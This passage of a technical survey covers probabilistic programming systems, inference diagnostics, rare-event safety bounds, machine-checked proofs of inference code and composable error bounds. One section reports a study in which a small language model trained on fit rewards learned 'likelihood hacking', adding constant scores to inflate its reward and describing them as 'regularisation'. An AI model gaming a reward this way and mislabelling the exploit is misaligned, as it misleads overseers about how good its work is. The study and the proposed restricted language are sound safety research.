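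The same approach would work for a small fault tree, but for a large plant the user would have to find by hand the kind of shortcut that Dice looks for automatically. Bob Carpenter, a Stan developer, points out in *Yes, despite what you may have heard, you can easily fit hierarchical mixture models in Stan* (2016) that summing can succeed where discrete sampling gets stuck. He also mentions models where discrete sampling is "challenging if not impossible", such as Ising models, which are grids of interacting switches.

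### Pyro, NumPyro and variational inference

A Pyro model is an ordinary Python function in which every random choice has a name. The system can run the function and record all the named choices in a *trace*. It can also use *effect handlers* to change what the choices do without changing the code, so users can answer many questions with one model. *Composable Effects for Flexible and Accelerated Probabilistic Programming in NumPyro* (Phan, Pradhan and Jankowiak, 2019) describes several of these handlers. In the two-pump example, a `trace` handler would record whether there was an outage and which pumps stopped, while a `condition` handler would fix the main pump to "stopped".

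NumPyro uses Pyro's modelling language but runs on JAX, a library that differentiates and compiles numerical Python code. Phan and colleagues rewrote the no-U-turn sampler as a loop so that JAX could compile all of it. On a small model with a hidden state that changes over time, a leapfrog step took 0.09 milliseconds in NumPyro, 0.53 in Stan and 30.5 in Pyro. On a regression with over half a million data points, a step took 136 milliseconds in Stan on an ordinary processor and 1.5 in NumPyro on a graphics processor. With the same kind of processor and numerical precision, NumPyro was only about twice as fast as Stan on the regression. These figures are from 2019, but they show that much of the speed comes from engineering rather than the choice of algorithm.

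Pyro's best-supported method is *stochastic variational inference*, which turns inference into optimisation. The user writes a second program, the *guide*, that defines a family of simple distributions $q(z)$ over the unknowns $z$. The system then adjusts the guide to bring it closer to the posterior. Pyro's *SVI Part I* gives the quantity to maximise, the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO:

$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\big[\log p(x, z) - \log q(z)\big]$$

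Here $p(x, z)$ is the model's joint density for the data $x$ and the unknowns. The term $\log p(x, z)$ is high when the guide picks values that fit both the prior and the data. The term $-\log q(z)$ rewards the guide for spreading out, since otherwise it would collapse onto the single best value. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}$ means an average over draws from the guide, which the system can estimate by sampling. The name comes from the identity

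$$\log p(x) - \text{ELBO} = \text{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big),$$

where $p(x)$, the *evidence*, is the total probability of the data, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the guide is from the posterior. It is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds $\log p(x)$.

For the two pumps, suppose the main pump has stopped and the guide gives an outage probability 1/2. The joint probabilities are 0.02 with an outage and 0.0098 without, so the ELBO is

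$$\tfrac12 \log\frac{0.02}{0.5} + \tfrac12 \log\frac{0.0098}{0.5} \approx -3.576,$$

while $\log 0.0298 \approx -3.513$. Raising the guide's outage probability to 0.67, the correct value, closes the gap.

In most real models, the guide's family doesn't contain the posterior, so some gap remains however long the optimisation runs. The size of the gap is also unknown, because calculating it requires $\log p(x)$, which is too hard to compute. But the method can handle very large data sets. In 2022, Fritz Obermeyer, Martin Jankowiak and colleagues used Pyro to analyse 6.4 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes and estimate which mutations helped the virus spread.

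### What the diagnostics check

Users of these systems get warnings when something looks wrong. The best-known check, *R-hat*, compares several chains of draws that started in different places. Stan's *Posterior Analysis* defines it as

$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N} W + \frac{1}{N} B}{W}},$$

where $N$ is the number of draws in each chain, $W$ is the average variance within a chain, and $B/N$ is the variance of the chains' means. If two long chains each have variance 1 but their means are 0 and 2, then $B/N = 2$ and R-hat is about 1.73. A common rule is to keep sampling until it falls below 1.01. Stan also splits each chain in half, which reveals chains that are still drifting.

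The *effective sample size* accounts for the correlation between successive draws. For $N$ draws it is $N / (1 + 2\sum_t \rho_t)$, where $\rho_t$ is now the correlation between draws $t$ steps apart. If the correlation halves with every step, the sum is 1, so 3,000 draws count as only 1,000 independent ones. Stan reports a separate effective sample size for the tails of the distribution, based only on the 5% and 95% quantiles.

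A *divergence* is a simulated path whose energy has drifted far from its starting value. It often means that the sampler can't enter a sharply curved part of the landscape. In an example from Stan's *Visual MCMC diagnostics*, a small model of test-coaching results from several schools produces 124 divergences. Rewriting the model with different parameters often fixes the problem.

*Simulation-based calibration*, which Sean Talts and colleagues proposed in 2018, tests the model and sampler together. The user draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data from it, and runs inference on those data. If inference is correct, the original parameter is another draw from the posterior, so it should be equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among 99 independent posterior draws. If the ranks pile up at both ends after many repetitions, the computed posterior is too narrow.

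These checks catch many faults, but a model can pass all of them and still give a wrong answer. If a distribution has two separate regions of high probability and every chain starts in the same one, the chains will agree and R-hat will be close to 1. Calibration averages over many simulated data sets, so it can miss a failure on the data set being analysed. According to Stan's manual, convergence is certain only as the number of draws grows without limit, and in practice users "hope that the finite number of draws is large enough".

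### Rare events

Suppose a specification requires the probability of some harm to stay below $10^{-6}$, and an analyst can draw independent samples from exactly the right distribution. If the true probability is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ samples is $(1-p)^n$. To bring this down to 5% when $p = 10^{-6}$, we need

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-6}} \approx 3 \text{ million}.$$

Three million samples with no harmful ones would therefore be just enough to support the claim at 95% confidence. Estimating $p$ with a standard error of a tenth of $p$ would take about 100 million samples, since the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

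A typical Stan run keeps 4,000 draws. Even if these were independent and all harmless, they would rule out only probabilities of harm above about 0.00075, which is 750 times the limit. Running the sampler for longer helps only if its distribution is accurate enough. If the distribution's probability for the harmful event is off by 0.00001, the error is ten times the limit, and none of the diagnostics would detect it.

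Variational inference can also miss rare harmful events. If a guide matches the posterior except that it leaves out a harmful event of probability $10^{-6}$, its KL divergence from the posterior is $-\log(1 - 10^{-6})$, or about one millionth. This is far smaller than the usual noise in an ELBO estimate, so the optimisation could discard the only event that the specification is about.

Averaging probabilities makes better use of samples than counting events, and Stan's manual recommends it for discrete quantities. If the failure rates of the two pumps are uncertain, the analyst can calculate the exact probability of no flow for each posterior draw of the rates, then average the results. A few thousand draws may then estimate even a tiny probability well. But they can still miss a rare possibility that matters. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the pumps share a hidden defect, which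 would raise the probability of harm to 1%. That possibility alone contributes $10^{-6}$ to the total probability of harm, and 4,000 independent draws would miss it about two times in three. Sampling is a good way to learn the failure rates, but proving that the probability of harm stays below the limit requires another method.

### Systems that grew out of semantics

Gen, a language embedded in Julia, lets users assemble their own inference algorithms, which its designers call *programmable inference*. Every model has a few standard operations, including one that runs the model and returns a trace and another that calculates the density of a given trace. Importance sampling, for example, needs only these two. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) considers this flexibility Gen's biggest advantage, but warns that beginners may find it challenging.

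GenJAX brings the approach to graphics processors. *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* (Becker, Huot and colleagues, 2026) defines a small formal language and proves that its programs keep their meaning when the compiler turns one run into thousands of parallel ones. Ordinary JAX code fixes its random seed early, so a thousand parallel copies made afterwards with the same seed all get the same random numbers, as if one coin flip had been copied a thousand times. GenJAX makes the copies first and then assigns the seeds.

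The proof didn't noticeably slow GenJAX. On a model that infers a coin's bias from 50 flips, with 2,000 samples, GenJAX took 0.106 milliseconds, hand-written JAX 0.105 and NumPyro 0.151. Becker and colleagues also ran Conway's Game of Life backwards. In this game, each cell of a grid lives or dies according to its neighbours, and the task was to find an earlier state that leads to a given picture of 1,048,576 cells. GenJAX made 500 passes over the grid in about 2.8 seconds, and its answer reproduced 93% of the picture. A treewidth method would be infeasible here because its tables would cover more than a thousand cells at once. But GenJAX got 70,109 cells wrong, so its solution is a good approximation but isn't certified.

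Other recent work speeds up individual steps of inference. *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs* avoids recalculating a whole density when a sampler changes one value. In a model that sorts 200 data points into an unknown number of clusters, reassigning a point took 0.18 milliseconds, compared with 5.1 milliseconds in Gen. Gen was faster on 10 of the 16 kinds of move tested, but it sometimes computed wrong densities without warning when using an experimental feature that is off by default. *GradInf* estimates how an average outcome responds to a small change in a parameter, such as how a network queue grows as traffic increases. It runs the model at the original and changed values with shared randomness, so most of the noise cancels. The best of its new estimators improved on existing ones by a factor of 370.

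Two Haskell libraries are closer to category theory. monad-bayes, by Ścibior, Kammar and Ghahramani, builds different standard inference algorithms by stacking layers in different ways. One layer keeps many weighted runs, another pauses them at each observation, and a third records random choices so that later steps can revise them.

LazyPPL, by Staton and colleagues, generates a random value only when the program uses it. A model can therefore define an infinite list, such as all the future failure times of a pump, and the computer generates only the entries it needs. LazyPPL can skip the unused entries because drawing a random value and discarding it changes nothing, which is the discard law of Markov categories. Weighting a run breaks that law, so LazyPPL gives weighted programs a separate type.

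### Comparison

The last column lists large published examples, though not necessarily the largest. Their sizes measure different things, so the examples can't be ranked by size.

| System | What one can write | How inference runs | What users are assured of | Large example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | A density over a fixed number of real parameters | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Correct in the limit of infinitely many draws; diagnostics before that | Regression on over 500,000 data points |
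| Pyro | Python programs with discrete and continuous choices | Mostly variational inference | A lower bound on the log evidence, estimated by sampling | 6.4 million virus genomes |
| Gen and GenJAX | Programs with named random choices; GenJAX needs loops of fixed length | Algorithms that the user assembles | For GenJAX, a proof that parallel runs keep their meaning | Game of Life with 1,048,576 cells |
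| Dice | Finite-valued variables, functions and bounded loops | Exact, through decision diagrams | Exact answers, apart from rounding | Munin network, with about $10^{1622}$ paths |
| Diagrammatic tools | Kernels joined by wires | Matrix algebra or redrawing | Exact answers, with a time limit when treewidth is low | Part of a network for diagnosing newborns |

The diagrammatic row combines the time limit from Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's unimplemented algorithm with the newborn example from Jacobs and colleagues.

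### A source language above the others

Stan and Pyro are far better than categorical languages at computing answers. But people could write a model once in a categorical language and have software translate it for whichever system suits the question.

Part of this is easy, because many samplers need only a log density. *BlackJAX* (2024), a library of samplers, accepts densities from any probabilistic language as well as ones written by hand. SlicStan, a language that compiles to Stan, is also a precedent. Stan makes programmers divide a model into blocks, which separates related lines and makes it hard to package something like a pump as a reusable component. SlicStan removes the blocks from the source code, and its compiler sorts the lines into Stan's blocks. It does this with a type system and doesn't need string diagrams.

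The two-pump example shows what combining Dice with Stan could offer. Suppose the probabilities of an outage, a main-pump failure and a backup failure are unknown numbers $o$, $m$ and $b$. Dice's flowchart for "no flow" doesn't depend on their values, so a translator could turn it into the formula $o + (1-o)mb$. Stan could then use this formula to estimate the three numbers from service records. Dice would handle the discrete part exactly, and Stan would handle the continuous part. NumPyro can already sum over some discrete variables automatically, as its *Stochastic Variational Inference (SVI)* explains, so the gain over existing software would be largest for models with many discrete parts.

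Other parts of ARIA's wish list have no obvious translation into Stan or Pyro. Both require a distribution for every unknown, but a model may deliberately give no probabilities for a technician's choices. Someone would have to invent those probabilities, and the answer would then apply only to a technician who fits them, not to every possible technician. Densities also need a common base measure, as with the faulty sensor, and an error in the translator's handling of this would affect every system below it. Importing existing models would be harder still, since a Pyro model can contain arbitrary Python code.

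Fitting models to data would hardly justify a new source language by itself. A better reason is that a safety case needs several kinds of answer about the same plant. A sampler can estimate failure rates, an exact solver can analyze the fault tree, and a proof assistant can check the final bound. If engineers write a separate model for each tool, they could easily give the pumps a shared power supply in one model and separate supplies in another. A common language with a precise semantics could prevent such inconsistencies, but only if its translators are correct.

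## Proving that inference code is correct

Translating one model for several inference systems helps only if each system computes the distribution that the model defines. Bugs in inference code are hard to notice because nobody knows the right distribution in advance and a faulty sampler still returns plausible numbers. Proofs are one way to rule out these bugs, but "correct" has several meanings. A proof may show that an algorithm targets the right distribution, converges to it, or comes within a stated error of it after a given amount of computation. It may also show that the compiled code matches the mathematics.

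A sampler can be correct in the sense that it leaves the target distribution unchanged, but still fail to converge to it. For example, a sampler that never moves from its starting point leaves every distribution unchanged but never converges.

### Steps that preserve meaning

*Denotational Validation of Higher-Order Bayesian Inference* (Ścibior, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) treats an inference algorithm as a chain of steps, each of which rewrites a probabilistic program into a form that is easier to sample from. A step is valid if it preserves the program's unnormalised measure, so a chain of valid steps is also valid.

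One simple form is a list of weighted results. If the main pump has stopped, the two-pump model lists three results for the backup: down with weight 0.02 (an outage), down with weight 0.00049 (a separate failure), and running with weight 0.00931. Merging the two "down" entries into one with weight 0.02049 is valid because it doesn't change the measure.

Importance sampling takes more work to justify. Suppose a program draws $x$ from a prior with density $p$, and the rest of the program gives the run a weight $\ell(x)$. We would rather draw $x$ from another density $q$, the *proposal*, which produces useful values more often:

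```
Original                 With a proposal

x = sample from p        x = sample from q
                         score p(x)/q(x)
score l(x)               score l(x)
return x                 return x
```

The original program gives a set $A$ of results the weight $\int_A \ell(x)\,p(x)\,dx$. In the new program the two scores multiply, so the weight of $A$ is

$$\int_A \ell(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = \int_A \ell(x)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

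The factor $q(x)$ cancels, and the measure is unchanged. As with any importance sampler, this works only if $q$ is positive wherever $p$ is.

Ścibior and colleagues state the same fact without densities. If $\nu$ and $\mu$ are measures and $\nu$ is zero on every region where $\mu$ is zero, there is a weight function $\frac{d\nu}{d\mu}$, the *Radon–Nikodym derivative*, that turns $\mu$ into $\nu$. Sampling from $\mu$ and scoring with this function therefore means the same as sampling from $\nu$. Because the semantics is compositional, we can replace one with the other inside a larger program without checking the rest of it.

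In the two-pump model, suppose the proposal makes an outage as likely as not. An outage then gets the corrective weight 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and normal power gets 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. After the observation that the main pump has stopped, the weights are

$$0.5 \times 0.04 \times 1 = 0.02 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 \times 1.96 \times 0.01 = 0.0098,$$

exactly as before. The benefit is in the sampling error. To estimate the outage weight of 0.02 to a given accuracy, the original program needs 49 times as many runs, because only one in fifty of its runs contains an outage.

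A compiler can sometimes check the condition on $q$ before anything runs. This requires a type system in which a program's type records which random choices it makes and what values each can take. The compiler can then reject a proposal that leaves out values the model allows. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* cites a 2021 type system by Wang and colleagues that enforces this condition.

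### Particles and traces

*Sequential Monte Carlo* runs many copies of a program, called particles, side by side and pauses them at each observation. Particles that fit the data poorly end up with tiny weights, so the algorithm regularly replaces the population with a new one drawn from the old. If the particles have weights $r_1, \dots, r_n$ with total $w$, the algorithm picks particle $i$ with probability $r_i/w$ and gives its copy a weight of $w$. The particle's expected contribution is then $\frac{r_i}{w} \times w = r_i$, the same as before. Splitting a particle into $n$ copies, each with $1/n$ of its weight, also leaves its expected contribution unchanged.

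Ścibior and colleagues prove each of these steps valid, so the whole algorithm is valid for any number of particles and steps. But this result is about average weights. Users normally divide by the total weight of one run, and the resulting ratio is slightly biased unless there are many particles.

They also verify a version of *lightweight Metropolis–Hastings*, a Markov chain method that several probabilistic languages use. An early version of this algorithm used an incorrect acceptance ratio, and a very small program shows how such an error can change the answer. The program flips a fair coin, stops on heads, and flips once more on tails, so its trace is either one or two flips long.

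To propose a new trace, the algorithm cuts the current one at a random place, keeps what comes before the cut and redraws the rest. A trace with one flip has two places to cut, including the very end, where a cut changes nothing. From heads, the algorithm cuts at the start half the time, and the redrawn flip is tails half the time, so it proposes tails with probability 1/4. A trace with two flips has three places to cut, so from tails it proposes heads with probability only 1/6. If it accepted every proposal, it would settle where the moves in both directions balance, at 40% heads:

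$$0.4 \times \tfrac14 = 0.6 \times \tfrac16.$$

All the chains would agree on 40%, so R-hat would give no warning. The correct rule moves from trace $s$ to trace $t$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{w(t)\,(|s|+1)}{w(s)\,(|t|+1)}\right),$$

where $w$ is a trace's weight and $|s|$ is the number of choices in $s$. Here it accepts two thirds of the moves from heads to tails and all of those from tails to heads. Both directions then have probability 1/6, and the chain spends half its time on heads, as it should.

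Ścibior and colleagues acknowledge that the validity criterion has limits. A valid step need not make inference faster or more accurate, and their framework can't express convergence guarantees. It also can't express algorithms that use derivatives of the density, which rules out Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference, the main methods of Stan and Pyro.

### Convergence and error

To converge, a sampler must be able to reach every possible state, as well as preserve the distribution at each update. Suppose a model contains two sensors that always agree, and the sampler updates one at a time. To get from "both on" to "both off", it would have to pass through a state of probability zero, so it never does, even though each update preserves the distribution.

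In *Compositional Inference Metaprogramming with Convergence Guarantees*, Handa, Mansinghka and Rinard (2019) study programs that split inference into subproblems and apply a different Markov chain method to each. They prove that the combination converges if each method converges on its own subproblem and the way of choosing subproblems meets two conditions: any sequence of changes can be undone, and the subproblems together connect the whole space of traces. The second condition fails for the two sensors unless some subproblem contains both. Unlike older convergence proofs, this one allows the choice of subproblem to depend on the current trace. But like Stan's, the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many steps.

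For independent samples, a proof can give an explicit error. Sato, Aguirre and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Verification of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs*, designed a set of logics called PPV for reasoning about programs directly, without unfolding their semantics each time. One of their examples is a short recursive program that estimates the average of a quantity $h(x)$. At the $i$th sample it updates its running estimate $m$ to

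$$\frac{h(x) + (i-1)\,m}{i}.$$

The proof goes by induction. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of $h(x)$, and suppose the estimate from $i-1$ samples has variance $\sigma^2/(i-1)$. The new sample is independent, so the variance of the new estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 + (i-1)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{i-1}}{i^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{i}.$$

Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large deviation in terms of the variance, then shows that after $n$ samples the estimate is off by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $\sigma^2/(n\varepsilon^2)$. By this bound, about 400,000 runs are enough to estimate the two-pump failure probability of 0.02049 to within 0.001, with at most a 5% chance of missing. The usual normal approximation gives about 77,000 runs but, unlike Chebyshev's inequality, does not guarantee the 5% limit.

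PPV also handles conditioning, but Sato and colleagues assume that every program terminates and that none conditions on an event of probability zero, so a user has to establish both separately.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

A proof on paper can contain mistakes, and it usually describes an idealised algorithm instead of the code that runs. Proof assistants solve the first problem and can reduce the second.

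In *A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions*, Eberl, Hölzl and Nipkow (2017) built a compiler inside the proof assistant Isabelle that turns a small probabilistic program into a formula for the density of its result. A sampler can then use this formula. Their test program draws $x$ uniformly between 0 and 1, flips a coin that lands heads with probability $x$, and returns $x + 1$ on heads and $x$ on tails. A result $v$ below 1 means that $x = v$ and the coin landed tails, so its density is $1 - v$. A result between 1 and 2 means that $x = v - 1$ and the coin landed heads, so its density is $v - 1$. The compiler produces an equivalent but much longer formula, which Eberl and colleagues had to simplify.

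They proved that whenever the compiler returns a formula, it is a density for the program's meaning. The compiler returns nothing if none of its rules apply. The language has branches and five built-in distributions but no recursion or lists. It uses exact real numbers, so the theorem doesn't cover floating-point rounding errors. In 2023, Tassarotti and Tristan's ProbCompCert brought formal verification to a subset of Stan, a language used in practice.

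A program can avoid rounding by generating random numbers exactly. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has infinitely many binary digits, each a fair coin flip. The program can generate and store each digit only when needed. To compare two such numbers, it reads their digits in order until they differ, which takes two pairs of digits on average.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) verify samplers like this in the proof assistant Rocq in *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic*. Roughly, their specification for the uniform sampler is that for any suitable non-negative function $F$, the average of $F$ over the numbers the sampler returns is at most $\int_0^1 F(x)\,dx$. If $F$ is 1 on some interval and 0 elsewhere, this means the chance of landing in that interval is at most its length. By the same argument, the chance of landing outside the interval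 is at most the remaining length. So if the program always returns a number, the chance of landing in the interval must equal its length.

This is hard to prove because the program never holds a complete real number. Since a program can read at most $k$ digits in $k$ steps, Liu and colleagues treat the digits as $k$ coin flips made in advance. The flips divide the interval into $2^k$ equal pieces, and the average of $F$ becomes a sum over the pieces. As $k$ grows, the sum approaches the integral, and the logic allows an arbitrarily small error to cover the difference. They verify samplers for the uniform, exponential, normal and Laplace distributions.

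Discrete samplers can have even simpler proofs. The Fast Dice Roller produces a uniform whole number from 0 to $n-1$ using fair coin flips:

```
v = 1; c = 0
while v < n:
    v = 2v
    c = 2c or 2c+1, with probability 1/2 each
    if c >= n:
        v = v - n; c = c - n
```

The variable $c$ is always uniform on the integers from 0 to $v-1$. With $n = 3$, two flips make $c$ uniform on 0, 1, 2 and 3. If $c$ is 3, the program resets to its starting values and tries again. Otherwise it returns $c$, which is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. In *Verifying Sampling Algorithms via Distributional Invariants*, Zilken, Batz and colleagues (2025) use the uniformity of $c$ to prove the program correct for every $n$. Standard model checkers for probabilistic programs can test only finitely many values of $n$.

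Degenne describes a more general result in the Lean library Mathlib, a proof of the *disintegration theorem*, which shows that conditional distributions exist. Suppose a finite kernel takes an input $x$ and returns a pair $(y, z)$. Under mild conditions on the spaces, one can split it into a kernel that produces $y$ from $x$ and another that produces $z$ from $x$ and $y$. This is fairly easy for each separate $x$, but it is harder to choose all the conditional distributions so that they depend measurably on $x$ and $y$ jointly, as they must to form a kernel. The theorem guarantees that a posterior exists, but it doesn't provide an algorithm for computing one.

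The table shows what each machine-checked result leaves open. All of them also rely on the proof assistant's own checker.

| Work | Proof assistant | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eberl and colleagues | Isabelle | A density compiler for small programs without recursion | Floating-point rounding |
| Degenne | Lean | General theorems about kernels, including conditioning | Any link to inference software |
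| Liu and colleagues | Rocq | Exact samplers for four continuous distributions | Termination, and two standard facts about integrals that they assume as axioms |

Hirata and Minamide's work on quasi-Borel spaces in Isabelle is also part of the general theory. None of these projects verifies a complete system of the kind statisticians use, including its automatic differentiation, tuning and floating-point arithmetic.

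### How much of this needed category theory?

Most of these correctness proofs would work without categorical probability. The argument for importance sampling is a cancellation inside an integral. Zilken and colleagues reason about loops, and Liu and colleagues extend a logic designed for programs with mutable memory.

Category theory was most useful to Ścibior and colleagues. When a program is about to draw a random number, their inference engine stores the rest of the program as a function of that number. So the engine needs spaces of functions, and therefore quasi-Borel spaces, even when the model itself contains no random functions. Ścibior and colleagues also show that these spaces satisfy Anders Kock's short list of categorical axioms for measures, which imply familiar rules such as swapping the order of integration. These rules let them stay close to the standard proof for Metropolis–Hastings,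 even though the standard theory doesn't apply to their setting.

Programmers normally build such layers as *monads*, a structure from category theory for running steps in sequence. But the layer that handles particles breaks the monad laws, because regrouping the steps can change how it draws samples. Ścibior and colleagues therefore require only that the program's meaning obey the laws, which is enough for correctness.

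Mathlib had kernels before it had categories of them. Gaëtan Serré used Degenne's work to define the Markov category of Markov kernels and a looser category of s-finite kernels, which can break the discard law. Still, the categorical view fits an improvement Degenne made to the library. The first version built everything from an operation that returns both the intermediate value and the final one, which works only for s-finite kernels. Degenne later made sequential and parallel composition the basic operations, as in a string diagram, which let sequential composition work for all kernels.

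### When an AI writes the model

All of these proofs take the model as given. If an AI writes the model and is rewarded for how well it fits the data, the model can be flawed even when the inference code is correct.

*Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, which Staton co-wrote and ARIA's programme funded, tests this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write programs in PyMC, a Python library for probabilistic modelling. Each program had to model three coin flips, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the flips that occurred. In a proper model, the probabilities of the eight possible outcomes add up to 1, so none can exceed 1 and the reward can't be above zero.

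A program can inflate its reward by using a score command. A model of three fair coins gives every outcome a probability of 1/8, for a reward of about −2.1. Adding a constant 10 to the log score raises the reward to about 7.9. The posterior doesn't change, because normalising removes constant factors, so the program is no better as a model of the coins. The paper calls this *likelihood hacking* and says that a program hacks if the probabilities (or densities) it reports for all possible data don't add up to 1.

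In both training runs, the periodic checks found such programs by the fifth step. Some earned rewards between 7 and the cap of 20. The language model sometimes labelled the extra score "regularisation" or "smoothness", as if it were normal statistical practice. However, only 64 of 17,522 valid programs in one run, and 42 of 17,042 in the other, had a reward above zero. PyMC's command for adding scores appeared in 4.6% and 3.6% of valid programs, while fewer than 1% of programs from untrained models contained any apparent exploit. Because the runs lasted under 30 steps, they don't show how common hacking would become with longer training.

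The proposed remedy is a restricted language with three rules:

- The program must observe each data point exactly once, and can't use it in any other way before that.
- It can't add arbitrary scores.
- It can't add two densities together, which would double the total probability.

The researchers prove that no program in this language can hack. Each observation contributes one normalised factor, so the probability of the data is a product $q(y_1)\,q(y_2 \mid y_1)\cdots$, which sums to 1 over all possible data. A higher average reward on new data therefore means a closer fit to the process that generated them.

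They also built checkers for real languages. The PyMC checker rejected all 20 hand-picked exploits and accepted an honest program, but it can't catch every exploit, because Python code can alter almost anything while it runs. Stan is easier to check. Of 1,163 existing Stan models, 62% fit the restricted version of Stan with little or no change. The researchers expect about 80% to fit once that version includes mixtures and people replace improper priors (priors with infinite total weight) with very wide proper ones.

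The ban on scores needs to apply only to the models that an AI submits. Importance sampling depends on scores, but a trusted compiler can insert them afterwards, in steps that provably preserve the model's meaning. A more serious limitation is that a model can follow all the rules and still be false, like the two-pump model with separate outages.

### When an AI writes the proof

Formal proofs have taken a lot of work. The density compiler took about three months and 10,000 lines of Isabelle, a third of which covered general mathematics missing from the library. AI is reducing this work. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, says a failed strategy now wastes minutes instead of days. If proofs become this much faster to produce, verifying much larger pieces of inference software may be practical.

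Coretto formalised five classical results of statistics in Lean to see which assumptions the usual proofs leave out. The formal proofs used 32 conditions, and the textbooks and papers stated 22 of them and left nine implicit. The last was a gap in a well-known argument, which applies a law of large numbers at a randomly chosen point although the law holds only at fixed points. Statisticians already knew how to repair the gap, but a reader of the informal proof could easily miss it.

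A proof checker exposes gaps like this, but a formal theorem, like a specification, may not match the intended claim. Coretto cites three independent projects that found such mismatches. A prominent dispute concerns the same problem. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up under a smooth outside force, and published a Lean version of the proof. Bastounis and colleagues then argued that the Lean theorem establishes less than OpenAI's paper claims.

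Libraries can also contain hidden assumptions. StatLean, one of several statistical libraries that appeared in 2026, declares 44 axioms, most of them standard results included without proof. ARIA hopes that people will reuse verified parts, but only one of the new libraries builds on another, and they use six different versions of the Lean tools.

Proofs about inference code should be checked for assumptions that human authors also leave unproved, such as termination and a finite, positive total weight. An AI asked to prove that a program samples from its posterior could add the hypothesis that the total weight is finite, and the checker would accept the proof. If the program's total weight is infinite, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to that program.

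## Approximate answers with guaranteed error bounds

A verifier can show that a probability is below 0.03 by using a proven upper bound, without knowing that the exact value is 0.02049. The main reply to the objection that exact inference is intractable is therefore to compute an approximation, prove how far off it can be, and add that error to the answer. The hardness results still apply, so no fast method can guarantee a small error on every model with observations. But a method can always return a correct bound if the bound is allowed to be wide on hard models.

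### Two ways to measure an error

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

$$d_{TV}(P, Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac12 \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

If one weather model assigns good weather a probability of 0.8 and another assigns it 0.79, the distance between them is 0.01. The distance between two kernels is the distance between their outputs for the worst input. This measure suits safety claims because harm is an event, so if the approximate model assigns harm a probability of $q$ and is within distance $d$ of the full model, the full model assigns harm a probability of at most $q + d$.

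Total variation works badly for continuous quantities. A model in which the temperature is exactly 50 degrees and one in which it is exactly 50.1 are at distance 1, the maximum, because they never agree. The *Kantorovich distance* takes into account how far apart the outcomes are. It is the smallest average of $|X - Y|$ we can get by drawing $X$ from one distribution and $Y$ from the other, correlated however we like. For the two temperatures it is 0.1. If we instead set the distance between any two different outcomes to 1, the Kantorovich distance equals total variation.

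A Kantorovich bound limits the probability of exceeding a threshold only if there is a safety margin. Suppose the Kantorovich distance between the distributions of the real temperature $X$ and the modelled temperature $Y$ is $w$ degrees. The real temperature can exceed 51 while the modelled temperature stays at or below 50 only if they differ by more than one degree. When $X$ and $Y$ are paired to minimise their average difference, that average is $w$, so they differ by more than one degree with probability at most $w$. With a one-degree margin, an error of 0.01 degrees therefore adds at most 0.01 to the probability of overheating.

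### Why errors add

Suppose $f'$ approximates $f$, $g'$ approximates $g$, and the output of the first kernel feeds the second. For any input $x$ and event $A$, the error of the whole is

$$\sum_y g(A|y)\,[f(y|x) - f'(y|x)] \;+\; \sum_y [g(A|y) - g'(A|y)]\,f'(y|x).$$

In the first sum, $g(A|y)$ is between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest if $g(A|y)$ is 1 wherever $f$ exceeds $f'$ and 0 elsewhere. It then equals the total variation distance between $f(\cdot|x)$ and $f'(\cdot|x)$. The second sum is an average of differences that are each at most $d(g, g')$. Therefore

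$$d(g \circ f,\; g' \circ f') \le d(f, f') + d(g, g').$$

In a *metric-enriched* category, any two processes of the same type have a distance between them, and this inequality holds for every sequential composition. For string diagrams, we also want the combined error of processes run side by side to be at most the sum of their individual errors. In *Parametric Iteration in Resource Theories*, Di Giorgio, Sobocinski and Voorneveld (2025) use both conditions and note that finite kernels with total variation distance satisfy them.

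The proof is elementary and doesn't need category theory. Enrichment is useful because someone proves the inequality once, and engineers can then replace any box in any diagram with an approximation, knowing that the whole changes by at most that box's error, counted once for each time the box appears.

An error of at most 0.001 per step gives a total error of at most 0.1 over 100 steps. In general, this bound can't be made much tighter. If a model leaves out a permanent fault that occurs with probability 0.001 at each step, the plant has the fault after 100 steps with probability $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 0.095, while the model gives this a probability of 0. A bound of 0.1 is far too weak to verify a limit of one in a million, which would require an error per step below $10^{-8}$.

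### Equations with an error attached

In 2016, Radu Mardare, Prakash Panangaden and Gordon Plotkin introduced *quantitative equations*, written $s =_\varepsilon t$, which means that $s$ and $t$ are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. The rules for deriving them resemble those of ordinary algebra, except that they also track the error bound. For example, $s =_\varepsilon t$ and $t =_\delta u$ imply $s =_{\varepsilon + \delta} u$.

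Total variation has one special rule. Write $s +_\lambda u$ for the process that runs $s$ with probability $\lambda$ and $u$ otherwise. Then for all $s$, $t$ and $u$,

$$s +_\lambda u \;=_\lambda\; t +_\lambda u,$$

because the two sides can differ only when they don't run $u$. To compare the two weather models, let $\tau$ be the part they share, scaled up to a distribution. It gives good weather a probability of 0.79/0.99. Then

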